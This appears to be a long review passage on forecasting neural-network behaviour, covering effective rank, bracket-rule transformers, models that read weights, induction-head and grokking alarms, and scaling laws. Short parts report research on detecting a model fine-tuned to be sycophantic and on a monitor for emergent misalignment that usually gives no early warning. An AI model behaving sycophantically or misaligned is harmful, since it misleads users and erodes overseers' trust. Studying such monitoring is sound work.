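The strongest evidence for effective rank as a descriptor comes from quantization. Some of the 4-million-parameter models, trained with weak weight decay, had a good loss but a very low effective rank, and their loss became much worse after quantization. In this extreme case, effective rank indicated a weakness that the original loss did not.

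### Why the correlation disappears

Kulkarni and colleagues traced the correlation to the training settings, several of which change effective rank and loss in different ways.

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises, mainly in small models | Improves, then gets worse |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Worse in the smallest models, sometimes better in larger ones |
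| Higher learning rate | Changes little | Better in small models, worse in large ones |
| Higher learning rate at the end of training | Rises | Worse |
| More training text | Rises | Better |

The effect of batch size has a plausible explanation. In a small batch, common tokens dominate each update and push many rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions. A large batch averages over more text, which weakens this push and keeps the singular values more even. Past a certain size, however, larger batches don't improve the model.

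Adding training text was the only change that consistently both raised effective rank and improved loss. But Kulkarni and colleagues also increased the batch size from 32 to 512 as they added text, to keep the runs from becoming too long, and larger batches raise effective rank by themselves. The extra text may therefore have improved the loss while the larger batches produced much of the rise in effective rank.

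The result may also depend on model size. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the settings within each size, the correlation was close to zero for models with 4 and 8 million parameters, about −0.25 for the next three sizes, and −0.48 for those with 75 million. Only the last correlation was significant, and each was calculated from 18 runs. They suggest that the small models were more often trained with batches too large for them, which keeps effective rank high while the loss gets worse. If so, effective rank could be more informative for large models, but we can't tell from this study because its largest model is tiny by current standards.

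### Does low rank make small models decline?

Small Pythia models get worse towards the end of training, a problem called *saturation*. Earlier researchers blamed low effective rank, partly because the two appeared together. In the 14-million-parameter model, for example, the loss rises late in training just as the effective rank drops sharply.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, but with its attention and feed-forward layers running one after the other instead of in parallel. Neither the decline nor the drop in rank occurred. They then trained it on only 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32. The effective rank fell far below that of the first OLMo run, but the loss did not rise. A low effective rank is therefore not enough to cause saturation, although this run was shorter and had less time to decline.

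They also say that low rank is not necessary for saturation. Their experiment doesn't show this, since the one model that declined also had a low rank. To test the claim, they would need to find a model that declines while its rank stays high, or keep Pythia's rank high and see whether it still declines. They suspect that Pythia's parallel layers caused the decline, and note that its matrix had a much larger spectral norm.

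Kulkarni and colleagues advise against stopping training when effective rank begins to fall, because some of their best models had a fairly low effective rank.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried other descriptors, including the average similarity between the vectors for different tokens, how evenly those vectors point in all directions, and the effective rank of the final layer's activations. None reliably predicted performance. The largest improvement in R² was 0.071, from using the effective rank of the activations to predict loss after fine-tuning on Python, and it shrank to 0.030 for mathematical text. They recommend comparing such descriptors only between models with matching training settings, and never using them in place of tests.

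Their results show how training settings can produce a strong correlation across a mixed collection, a possibility that the study of 499 published models did not rule out. They did not examine the tail index, so their results do not directly contradict that study.

### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Internal structure was a better predictor in an experiment with a much narrower question. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify sequences of brackets as valid or invalid. A network could learn one of two rules. Under the counting rule, a sequence is valid if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. The sequence `(())` is valid under both rules, and `())` under neither. The sequence `())(`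 is valid only under the counting rule, because its second closing bracket has no earlier opening bracket to match.

The training data contained only sequences where the rules agree. All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new sequences of this kind, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 sequences where the rules disagree. Some networks accepted all of these, as the counting rule requires, while others rejected nearly all.

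The networks had one to three layers, two or four attention heads per layer and three levels of weight decay, with 15 random variations of each combination. An *attention head* determines how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. Depth and weight decay strongly influenced which rule a network learned, but some networks with identical settings still differed by more than 90 percentage points on the unfamiliar sequences because of their random starting weights or the order of their training data.

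Li and colleagues predicted the rule using only attention on familiar sequences. They searched for heads that distinguish positions where the sequence up to that point has more closing brackets than opening ones, which the nesting rule forbids, from other positions. A head counted if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant sequences. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the unfamiliar sequences, as the nesting rule requires. The absence of such a head was less informative, since about a third of the networks that rejected most of these sequences had none.

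Li and colleagues also compared the heads with two other predictors, one using only the training settings and one using general attention statistics, such as how much attention falls on the end of the sequence. The table gives the AUC for picking out the networks that follow the nesting rule. The random split used 150 networks for fitting and 120 for testing, and the harder split held out all 30 networks with one combination of depth and weight decay.

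| Predictor | Random split | Unseen combination |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Bracket-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

On the random split, the training recipe was a better predictor than the network's internals. The recipe's fall to 0.54 on the harder split was almost inevitable, because the 30 held-out networks all had the same depth and weight decay and differed only in the number of heads, which had no significant effect on the rule. The harder split does show that attention can distinguish between networks with nearly the same recipe.

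### A sign need not be a cause

Li and colleagues then tested whether the networks needed these attention patterns. They replaced the attention in every head with equal attention to all earlier tokens and ran the networks again on the unfamiliar sequences.

The result depended on the kind of head. Some heads consistently gave the most attention to the forbidden positions. Without these heads' attention patterns, networks followed the nesting rule less closely. A more common kind switched its focus depending on whether the whole sequence ended with too many closing brackets. Networks with this kind followed the rule more closely without its attention pattern, even though the pattern had predicted that a network would follow the rule.

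One possible explanation is that the second kind of head is a by-product of learning the nesting rule, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar input. Either way, its presence can indicate that a network has learned the rule, just as a symptom can identify a disease without causing it. But the prediction is safe to use only while that connection holds, and it could fail without warning if a developer changed the training method so that these heads appeared for some other reason.

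The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar sequences were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested a component only on familiar input could therefore conclude that it does nothing, even though it matters a great deal on unfamiliar input.

A second experiment trained 79 language models of about 19 million parameters to turn English statements into questions. For "The cat that can swim will sleep", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, giving "Will the cat that can swim sleep?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the cat that swim will sleep?" Li and colleagues again trained the models on sentences that fit both rules, and looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary.

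The presence of these heads predicted that a model followed the correct rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. Since 59 of the 79 models had one, we can infer that about two thirds of the models followed the correct rule. Calling every model correct would therefore have given a precision of about 0.67, so checking for the heads improved precision by only about 0.09. Disabling them barely changed the models' behaviour.

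### Why a narrow question may be easier

Many weaknesses can produce the same average loss. One model may know less vocabulary, while another handles long sentences badly. To predict that loss, a single number computed from one matrix would have to reflect all these weaknesses in the right proportions. Li and colleagues only had to decide between two rules, and they knew which positions in a sequence would distinguish them. They also had hundreds of networks whose answers they could check.

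The choice of an interpretable descriptor seems to have mattered less. General attention statistics, which ignore the nesting rule, predicted the same outcome about as well as the bracket-tracking heads did. This suggests that the advantage came mainly from the narrow question and the large set of comparable networks. That explanation remains a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in many other ways and Li and colleagues did not test effective rank on their networks. Chemists' equations also worked best for one activity within one series of compounds, but this is only an analogy.

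A narrow question, such as which of two rules a network learned, may leave out the right answer. Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar sequences. They accepted any sequence that began with an opening bracket, though none relied on this shortcut for familiar sequences. Li and colleagues found this by running the networks on the unfamiliar sequences, not by examining their attention. They also expect individual heads to be less informative in larger models, where it is harder to say in advance which rules a network might have learned. Researchers who look for precursors of an ability during training face a similar difficulty.

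### Language models that read weights

A language model might get around this difficulty by choosing what to look for in a network. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could do this from weights printed as text. It named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play and the language that each of three small text models was trained on. The researchers ran most tasks only one to four times, and they did not state their grading rules or check how far prior knowledge could produce the same answers.

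In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 and added such checks. Claude identified all ten untrained networks as untrained. It named the right Atari game in 14 of 20 attempts, and in all 15 runs on text models it found the attention head that copies earlier text. One of the three text models had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters, but Claude gave "English" as the training language in all 15 runs, so it scored the same as a program that always gives that answer.

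Image classifiers make the role of prior knowledge easier to see. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined networks with about 125,000 weights, without tools. It recognized two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of vehicles and animals, with 90% and 92% confidence. The experimenter then reordered a network's outputs without changing its accuracy. Claude still found the four vehicle outputs in their new positions, but it labelled them in the usual CIFAR-10 order, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong.

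It also examined a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. Claude correctly noticed that a feature resembling dark green favoured the output for trees, but it took that output to be "frog" and said with 70% confidence that the images were photographs of animals. Most of these tests were single runs, but they show that a model can calculate a real property of a network from its weights and then give it a familiar but wrong meaning.

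Prior knowledge does not explain all of these results. *Computation, not weight access* reports that the models could no longer name the games once the weights were shuffled within each matrix. The study also rearranged the hidden units of two small networks and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes the weights but not what the network computes. GPT-6 Astra's description of each network stayed the same.

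The same study tested a criticism of the original report, that it had mixed two abilities: reading a small network's weights unaided, and analysing a larger network by writing and running code. The researchers trained networks to predict deaths among simulated patients, and planted an artificial relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. GPT-6 Astra had to find the relationship and write a simple equation that reproduced the network's predictions. These are the results for networks with 3,457 weights:

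| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Relationships found | R² of its equation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights as text, no tools | 4 of 6 | 0.33–0.88 |
| A calculator and the weights | 6 of 6 | 0.92–0.96 |
| A calculator and the network's predictions only | 6 of 6 | 0.92–0.96 |

Without tools, GPT-6 Astra had found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With the calculator, it found the relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, so size was a problem only when it had to do the arithmetic itself. It also reported no planted relationship in any of the 21 calculator runs where there was none. In effect, it found the relationship by choosing good tests to run on the networks, and being able to see the weights made no measurable difference.

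Simple programs were strong competitors. In another task, the researchers trained a network on records that omitted some deaths among women farmers over 65. GPT-6 Astra with a calculator identified this group in all six runs. A short search program found nearly the same group in under a second, but put the age limit at 70. The comparison somewhat favours the program because its designers knew what kind of group to search for, while GPT-6 Astra had to work that out.

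Specialized training does not remove the need for computation either. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to read the weights of small transformers and simulate them. Its accuracy was stuck at 45% at first because it had learned to take part of the answer from the input and ignore the weight matrices. It improved, reaching up to 99%, only after the researchers divided the calculation into steps. They concluded that the difficulty lay in combining the steps, not in access to the weights.

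The patient networks had at most 20 inputs and responded smoothly to them, so a program could explore their behaviour thoroughly. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so weights might add more there. The evidence so far is limited and conflicting. Takehi and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of language models and tested whether it could identify the one fine-tuned to be sycophantic, or to tell users what they want to hear. It failed in all four attempts from the weights alone, but chose correctly for all three pairs when it could also see the models' attention patterns on prompts it chose. In Kundu's version, Claude chose correctly from the weights in all six runs. Those runs covered only three pairs, twice each, so if Claude tended to repeat its answer for a given pair, guessing would get all six right about one time in eight.

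## Forecasting when an ability will appear during training

The predictions so far concern networks that have finished training. This section is about predicting, during training, whether and when an ability will appear. Much of the research uses induction heads, because they form abruptly and researchers know what they depend on.

### Induction heads and previous-token heads

Given the text "A B C A", a language model with an induction head will predict B next, because B followed A the first time. Two attention heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The first, a *previous-token head*, copies information about each token into the next position, so B's position also records that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head at the second A attends to the position that records a preceding A and raises the probability of the token there, which is B. The induction head uses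 what the first head wrote, so an ordinary one-layer transformer can't do this.

The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, so researchers test for it by showing a model a random sequence twice and measuring the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 *nats* (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs repeatedly, and worse at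 predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously been followed by "Dursley".

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that a single head could use information about the preceding token. One-layer models, which had hardly any in-context learning before, then acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit matters, but it gives no advance warning of the ability, because the induction heads and the ability appeared together. For the large models, they had only 15 checkpoints, too few to separate events close in time. They also caution that some other change, such as learning to combine layers, could have caused both the heads and the ability to appear.

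### Hidden progress and grokking

An ability can appear suddenly even though the network has been making progress towards it for a long time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on lists of random values, each +1 or −1, where the correct answer is the product of a few of them. Knowing all but one of the relevant values doesn't help predict the answer, so accuracy stays near chance for most of training and then rises quickly. If the networks were searching at random, a few would succeed early, but none did in a million trials. Meanwhile, the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily. Barak and colleagues call such a quantity a *progress measure*, meaning a number computed from the state of training that helps predict when the network will succeed.

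In a related phenomenon called *grokking*, a network memorizes its training examples early but starts answering new ones correctly only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They found that the transformer uses waves of five frequencies to represent the numbers as angles, which it adds by rotation, as one adds hours on a clock face.

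This let them construct two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when they keep only those five frequencies in its output, and *excluded loss* is its loss on the training data when they remove them. By epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network had memorized its examples. Ordinary test loss stayed flat from then until epoch 9,400, but restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, which showed that the new circuit was forming. Test loss then dropped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

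The circuit was thus visible thousands of epochs before the ability appeared. But Nanda and colleagues used the finished network to identify the five frequencies to track, so someone watching the run as it happened would not have known them. They also say they have no general way to predict when the transition will happen.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) measures the distance between a network's internal representations of different answers, relative to the spread among examples with the same answer. It predicts grokking when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Across eight training runs with different random seeds, the warning came an average of 950 steps before grokking, with a standard deviation of 250 steps. A warning based on the total size of the weights came 450 steps after grokking.

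The lead time varied much more between tasks. It was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division and 14,800 for combining permutations, so an alarm on a new task would be little help in predicting when grokking will come. On the permutation task, the weight-size alarm also came 12,600 steps early. All eight runs in the seed test eventually grokked, so that test couldn't measure false alarms.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, predict the length of the delay itself. After memorization, weight decay shrinks the weights, and grokking comes at about the time their squared size V falls to a threshold V*. The delay in steps is

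delay ≈ ln(V_mem / V*) / (2κηλ),

where V_mem is the squared size at memorization, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay and κ a correction for the optimizer, about 0.24 for a one-layer transformer. If η is 0.001, λ is 1 and the squared size has to fall tenfold, the delay is 2.30/0.00048, or about 4,800 steps.

Truong and colleagues set κ and V* using one combination of settings, then predicted the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. The error rose to 23.3% over 46 runs that included other tasks and architectures. When they froze the size of the weights or switched off weight decay after memorization, none of six networks grokked, while all three networks left alone did. The delay differs by about 20% even between runs with identical settings, so the formula captures the effect of the settings but probably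 can't predict which of two such runs will grok first.

### Dividing a training run into stages

These measures require researchers to know what to look for. The *local learning coefficient* is more general. It describes how many small changes to a network's weights leave its loss almost unchanged. Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of it, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

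V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a logarithmic factor, and λ (here not weight decay) is the coefficient. For two weights with loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only w₁², the second weight is free to vary, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A lower coefficient means that more of the network's weights can vary freely, and so that the network is simpler in this sense.

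In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They used the plateaus in the coefficient's curve to divide the run into five stages. They then looked for what had changed in each stage and found nothing notable in the fifth.

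| Training steps | What the model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four tokens, and use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning |

The order of the last two stages suggests that previous-token heads could be an early sign of induction. Hoogland and colleagues found the plateaus by smoothing the curve of a completed run, so they didn't forecast anything from the coefficient itself. A plateau also doesn't show what will come next.

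### Forecasting from the training settings

It is possible to forecast induction heads before training starts, without examining any weights. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the batch size B (the number of sequences in each update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each sequence). They found that the number of updates before induction heads begin to form is about

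U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

With a batch size of 16 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because both counts equal U × B × C and share the same factor B × C, which ranged from about 500 to 2 million. Repeating six of the configurations with two more seeds gave similar formation times.

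Aoyama and colleagues also tested whether induction heads form at all, using artificial text in which they controlled repetition. When 10% of tokens were the second occurrence of a token, the heads formed if the same token followed both occurrences 30% of the time, but not if it did so 20% of the time. Networks don't learn to copy from text with too little reliable repetition, because copying barely improves their predictions.

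The equation gives one prediction for each configuration, so it can't distinguish between runs that differ only in their random seed. It also can't be used to tell whether a particular run is on schedule, which requires looking inside the network.

### A forecast for each run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether the previous-token head could provide such a forecast. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction counted as present once a model's advantage in predicting repeated random sequences reached 2 nats at two consecutive evaluations. An advantage of 2 nats makes the correct token about seven times as likely. The alarm forecasting induction went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

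Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came before it in all 30 runs, by 825 to 1,125 steps, with a median of 975. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to develop induction earlier (rank correlation 0.977).

A rule based on the training loss achieved the same correlation, using the threshold that worked best in hindsight. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it was 25 steps late. It ranked the runs well because it detected induction as it was happening. Howe had planned to compare the two rules on rank correlation alone, but reports that this was a mistake because a forecast needs both accuracy and lead time. Early signs of copying in the models' output were uncorrelated with the timing (−0.03).

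Howe turned the alarms into forecasts with conformal prediction, the method chemists use to set intervals from past errors. Fifteen runs gave an interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the event fell inside it in all of the other 15. Someone who knew only the settings and the results of earlier runs could have predicted the event to within a range of 1,750 steps, and the alarm narrowed that range to 300. Fifteen successes are still a small sample, and a method that covers only 82% of runs would achieve them about one time in twenty.

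Howe then fixed the rule, published it, and trained new models with different settings. The table includes *blocked runs*, in which the ability cannot form. In the first test, ten of these used text without repetition and five used one-layer models.

| What changed | Events inside the interval | Median lead, in steps | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random seed | 15 of 15 | 975 | 0 of 15 |
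| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 1,012 | 0 of 3 |
| A new artificial language | 9 of 10 | 987.5 | 0 of 3 |

Blocked runs, in which the ability is kept from appearing, are necessary because an alarm that goes off in every run would also precede every event. Howe expected the previous-token head to form even in text without repetition and cause false alarms, but its score never exceeded 0.061. In this language the next token depended only on the current one, so without repetition, the token before the current one didn't help predict the next.

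Public models confirm the order of events but can't test the forecasts, because the Pythia and OLMo suites each provide only one run per configuration, with checkpoints far apart. In five sets of Pythia checkpoints, the previous-token head was clearly present at 1.07 billion tokens, but induction wasn't until about 2.1 billion. Two generations of OLMo models had the same order. For Pythia's batch and context sizes, Aoyama and colleagues' equation gives about 820 million tokens, which is somewhat early. The timing also varies greatly between recipes. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters and found that the induction circuit took up to 20–25 billion tokens to form on one widely used data set.

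### When the precursor has another use

Howe next designed a language to make the alarm fail. In it, the next token depends partly on the previous token, so a previous-token head is useful even if nothing repeats. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs, between steps 650 and 4,400, although induction never appeared.

The precursor is necessary for induction but not sufficient. It was a reliable sign of coming induction in the first language because it was used only in the induction circuit. Once it had a second use, it could appear without induction following. Attending to the previous token is useful for many purposes in natural language, so this failure is probably more relevant to real models than the earlier success.

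Howe fixed this by requiring both the previous-token head and the first signs of copying in the model's output at the same evaluation. Copying alone was also unreliable, giving brief false alarms in two of ten runs. Together, the two signals gave no false alarms in ten blocked runs in either language. In the new language, the combined alarm perfectly ranked the ten runs in which induction appeared, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. Howe had chosen the combination before seeing these results.

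The internal signal may contribute less to this result than it seems to. If the previous-token head forms early in every run, the signs of copying determine when the combined alarm goes off. A test of the model's output would then provide most of the forecast, and the internal signal would mainly prevent false alarms. But the same early signs of copying had no relation to timing in the first language, so a forecaster can't know in advance which signal will be informative.

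Across all tests, Howe counts no false alarms from the properly combined alarm in 33 blocked runs. This result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and it applies only to the kinds of blocked run that Howe built.

### Failures in the grokking experiments

Before working with language models, Howe tried to forecast grokking in 466 training runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on recognizing handwritten digits. Several forecasts failed, and those failures shaped the later tests.

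The most successful forecaster on ordinary digit runs combined several signals and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay. Howe then tested it on runs with an intervention that held the weights at a size where ordinary networks never generalize. These networks generalized, but the forecaster no longer gave useful warning. It had learned to avoid false alarms by relying on weight size, and the intervention had removed the connection between weight size and grokking. A simpler probe of what the network represented still worked, with a lead of up to 16,400 steps, but it was more prone to false alarms when blocked runs resembled successful ones.

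Howe got both properties by combining the simple probe with a range of acceptable weight sizes, which came from earlier studies and was not fitted to these runs. Under the same intervention, this combined forecaster missed no events and gave 12,400 steps of warning.

Thresholds fitted to the arithmetic networks did not transfer to the digit networks either, and vice versa. On one set of arithmetic runs, no forecaster could keep false alarms below 5%, because some blocked runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did before grokking.

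The most instructive failure was a probe based on the spectrum of the network's internal representations. It needed no labelled data, and in validation it signalled grokking 34,200 steps ahead. But in a confirmation test that Howe had specified in advance, it raised false alarms in new blocked runs. Individual runs showed that it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's intervention. Some interventions changed both the spectrum and when grokking occurred, so the probe seemed to forecast grokking across a mixed collection of runs. Training settings similarly made effective rank falsely seem predictive in Kulkarni and colleagues' language models.

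Other spectral warnings haven't been tested this way. In 2026, Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer published indicators that change before transitions in four settings. According to Howe, they report no lead time, calibration or false-alarm rate, and no comparison with simpler rules. The failure of Howe's probe shows that a spectral signal can look excellent in validation for the wrong reason. But the probe measured something different from Hennick and Corlouer's indicators, so its failure doesn't show that theirs would fail too.

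### From a fixed delay to a proportion

The language-model forecast used a fixed interval of about 975 steps between the alarm and induction. Howe suspected that this interval would not always hold and tested it by changing the pace of training. Halving the learning rate made the interval 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The interval had held under the earlier changes because they happened to leave the pace of training almost the same.

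The ratio between the two times was much more stable. In 80 runs across both languages and all the settings, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to the event, with a range of 73.9% to 89.8%. If this pattern holds, the event would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm, with a central estimate of 1.19. Because Howe found the pattern after seeing the data, Howe tested it by fixing this range and then training five models at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside the range, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and there were no false alarms in new blocked runs.

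If the alarm comes at step 5,000, the new rule therefore predicts the event between steps 5,550 and 6,800, with a central estimate of 5,950, which gives 550 to 1,800 steps of warning. The old rule would have given steps 5,825 to 6,125, a range about a quarter as wide. If slower training delays the alarm to step 10,000, the new rule gives 11,100 to 13,600 and the old one gives 10,825 to 11,125, so the two ranges barely overlap.

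The range has to be wider for the rule to work across settings. For an alarm at step 5,000, it is 1,250 steps wide, while all 30 of the original runs acquired induction within 1,750 steps of one another. The new rule therefore adds little to what is known from past runs when the settings are familiar, and a forecaster would do better to calibrate a narrow interval for those settings. The rule is more useful for new settings, where past event times are no guide. Howe has no tested explanation for why the ratio is near 84%, so forecasters have no theory for predicting when it will change.

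### Evidence from finished runs and from live ones

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, finds that nearly all the evidence linking internal changes to later changes in behaviour is *retrospective*, meaning that it comes from runs whose outcome the researcher already knows. Typically, researchers analyse a finished mechanism, derive a measure from it and apply that measure to earlier checkpoints, as Nanda and colleagues did with restricted loss. In a *prospective* test, researchers commit to a forecast before the outcome exists. The review notes that the evidence for the local learning coefficient is also retrospective, and that no one has yet demonstrated a prediction in advance with it.

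Hindsight makes this kind of evidence look stronger than it is. A researcher who knows that an ability appeared can search earlier checkpoints for anything that changed first, and will usually find something. But they can't tell from that search how often the same change occurs in runs where the ability never appears.

Retrospective studies can still identify candidates for prospective tests. Barez and colleagues cite work on language models in which attention to grammatical structure formed before performance on a grammar test improved, and suppressing that attention delayed the improvement. They also mention that circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the models' factual knowledge improved. Both could be precursors, but before relying on them, a forecaster would have to set an alarm threshold and test it on new runs, including blocked ones.

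Even a monitor tested on separate runs may give no advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes one for *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the misalignment occurred, the alarm came first in four, at the same time in 16 and afterward in four, for a median lead of zero. The monitor's false-positive rate was only 2.0%, and all five false positives came in runs that later became misaligned. A developer could use such a monitor to stop a run that has gone wrong, but usually wouldn't get a warning beforehand.

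Howe's tests on new settings are prospective, but they cover only one ability, in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The records that show which forecasts came before the results are in Howe's own public repository rather than with a third party. All the experiments ran on a single consumer graphics card, so other researchers could repeat them cheaply.

Applying the method to a leading model would be much harder. The alarm has to be set on a known precursor, which researchers had already identified for induction but not for most abilities that worry developers. A developer also usually trains a leading model only once, which leaves no sibling runs for calibration and no blocked runs for counting false alarms. Howe suggests creating blocked runs by removing the training data that an ability needs. This is possible in principle at any size, but at full size each run would cost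 about as much as the original. Calibrating on smaller models instead would require the forecast to hold across model sizes.

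## Forecasting larger models from smaller ones

To forecast a larger model's abilities, developers usually measure how the loss of smaller models falls as training compute increases, extend that trend to the larger model, and convert the predicted loss into a benchmark score. This method doesn't use the smaller models' internal structure. An internal descriptor is worth using only if it improves on this forecast or works where the forecast fails.

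### Extrapolating the loss

A *scaling law* is an equation that researchers fit to the losses of smaller models. A common form is

L = E + A / C^β,

where C is the training compute, E is the loss that would remain however much compute developers used, and A and β are constants. Researchers count compute in FLOPs, the arithmetic operations that training requires. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the removable part of the loss, L − E, by the same factor.

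Suppose E is 1.8, and models trained with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs have losses of 3.40, 3.08 and 2.82. Subtracting E leaves 1.60, 1.28 and 1.02, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the remainder to about 80% of its previous value. At 10²³ FLOPs, after two more tenfold increases, the remainder is 1.02 × 0.8², or about 0.65, and the predicted loss is 2.45. Ignoring E and drawing a straight line through the logarithms of the losses would give a prediction of about 2.34, which is too low.

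The same mistake produced a larger error in a real case. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated from small models to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. An equation with separate terms for parameters and training tokens predicted a loss of 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight line predicted about 2.25, which is more than four times as far off. The training recipes differed slightly, because the small models trained only on web text, while Steerling-8B's data also included synthetic text, code and mathematics. The fit also left E very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 0.14 to 2.47, so a forecast can be fairly accurate at 8 billion parameters and still be of little use for much larger models.

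### From loss to benchmark scores

The next step relies on the fact that models with the same loss tend to have similar scores, even if they differ in size or length of training. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which this held across changes in architecture and in how text was split into tokens, as long as the pretraining data stayed the same.

Scores on individual tasks often change irregularly as models improve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, were very noisy, or showed no trend. The 39% measures how often a simple curve fits the results of existing models, not how often a forecast succeeds.

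Small choices also changed the trends. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on one text collection looked better on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, than models trained on another. The ranking reversed when they measured loss on programming code. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one research group's models but followed a clean curve in another's. The groups used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

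Some researchers predict scores directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law if developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. Many real comparisons don't meet that condition, but the paper also extends the law to other ratios.

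Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because a larger model usually gives the right answer a higher probability but may raise the probability of a wrong option even more. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most likely wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model then gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer twice the probability that the small model does.

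Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five model families in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of all the options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further. Therefore, to forecast accuracy, a researcher has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

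### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

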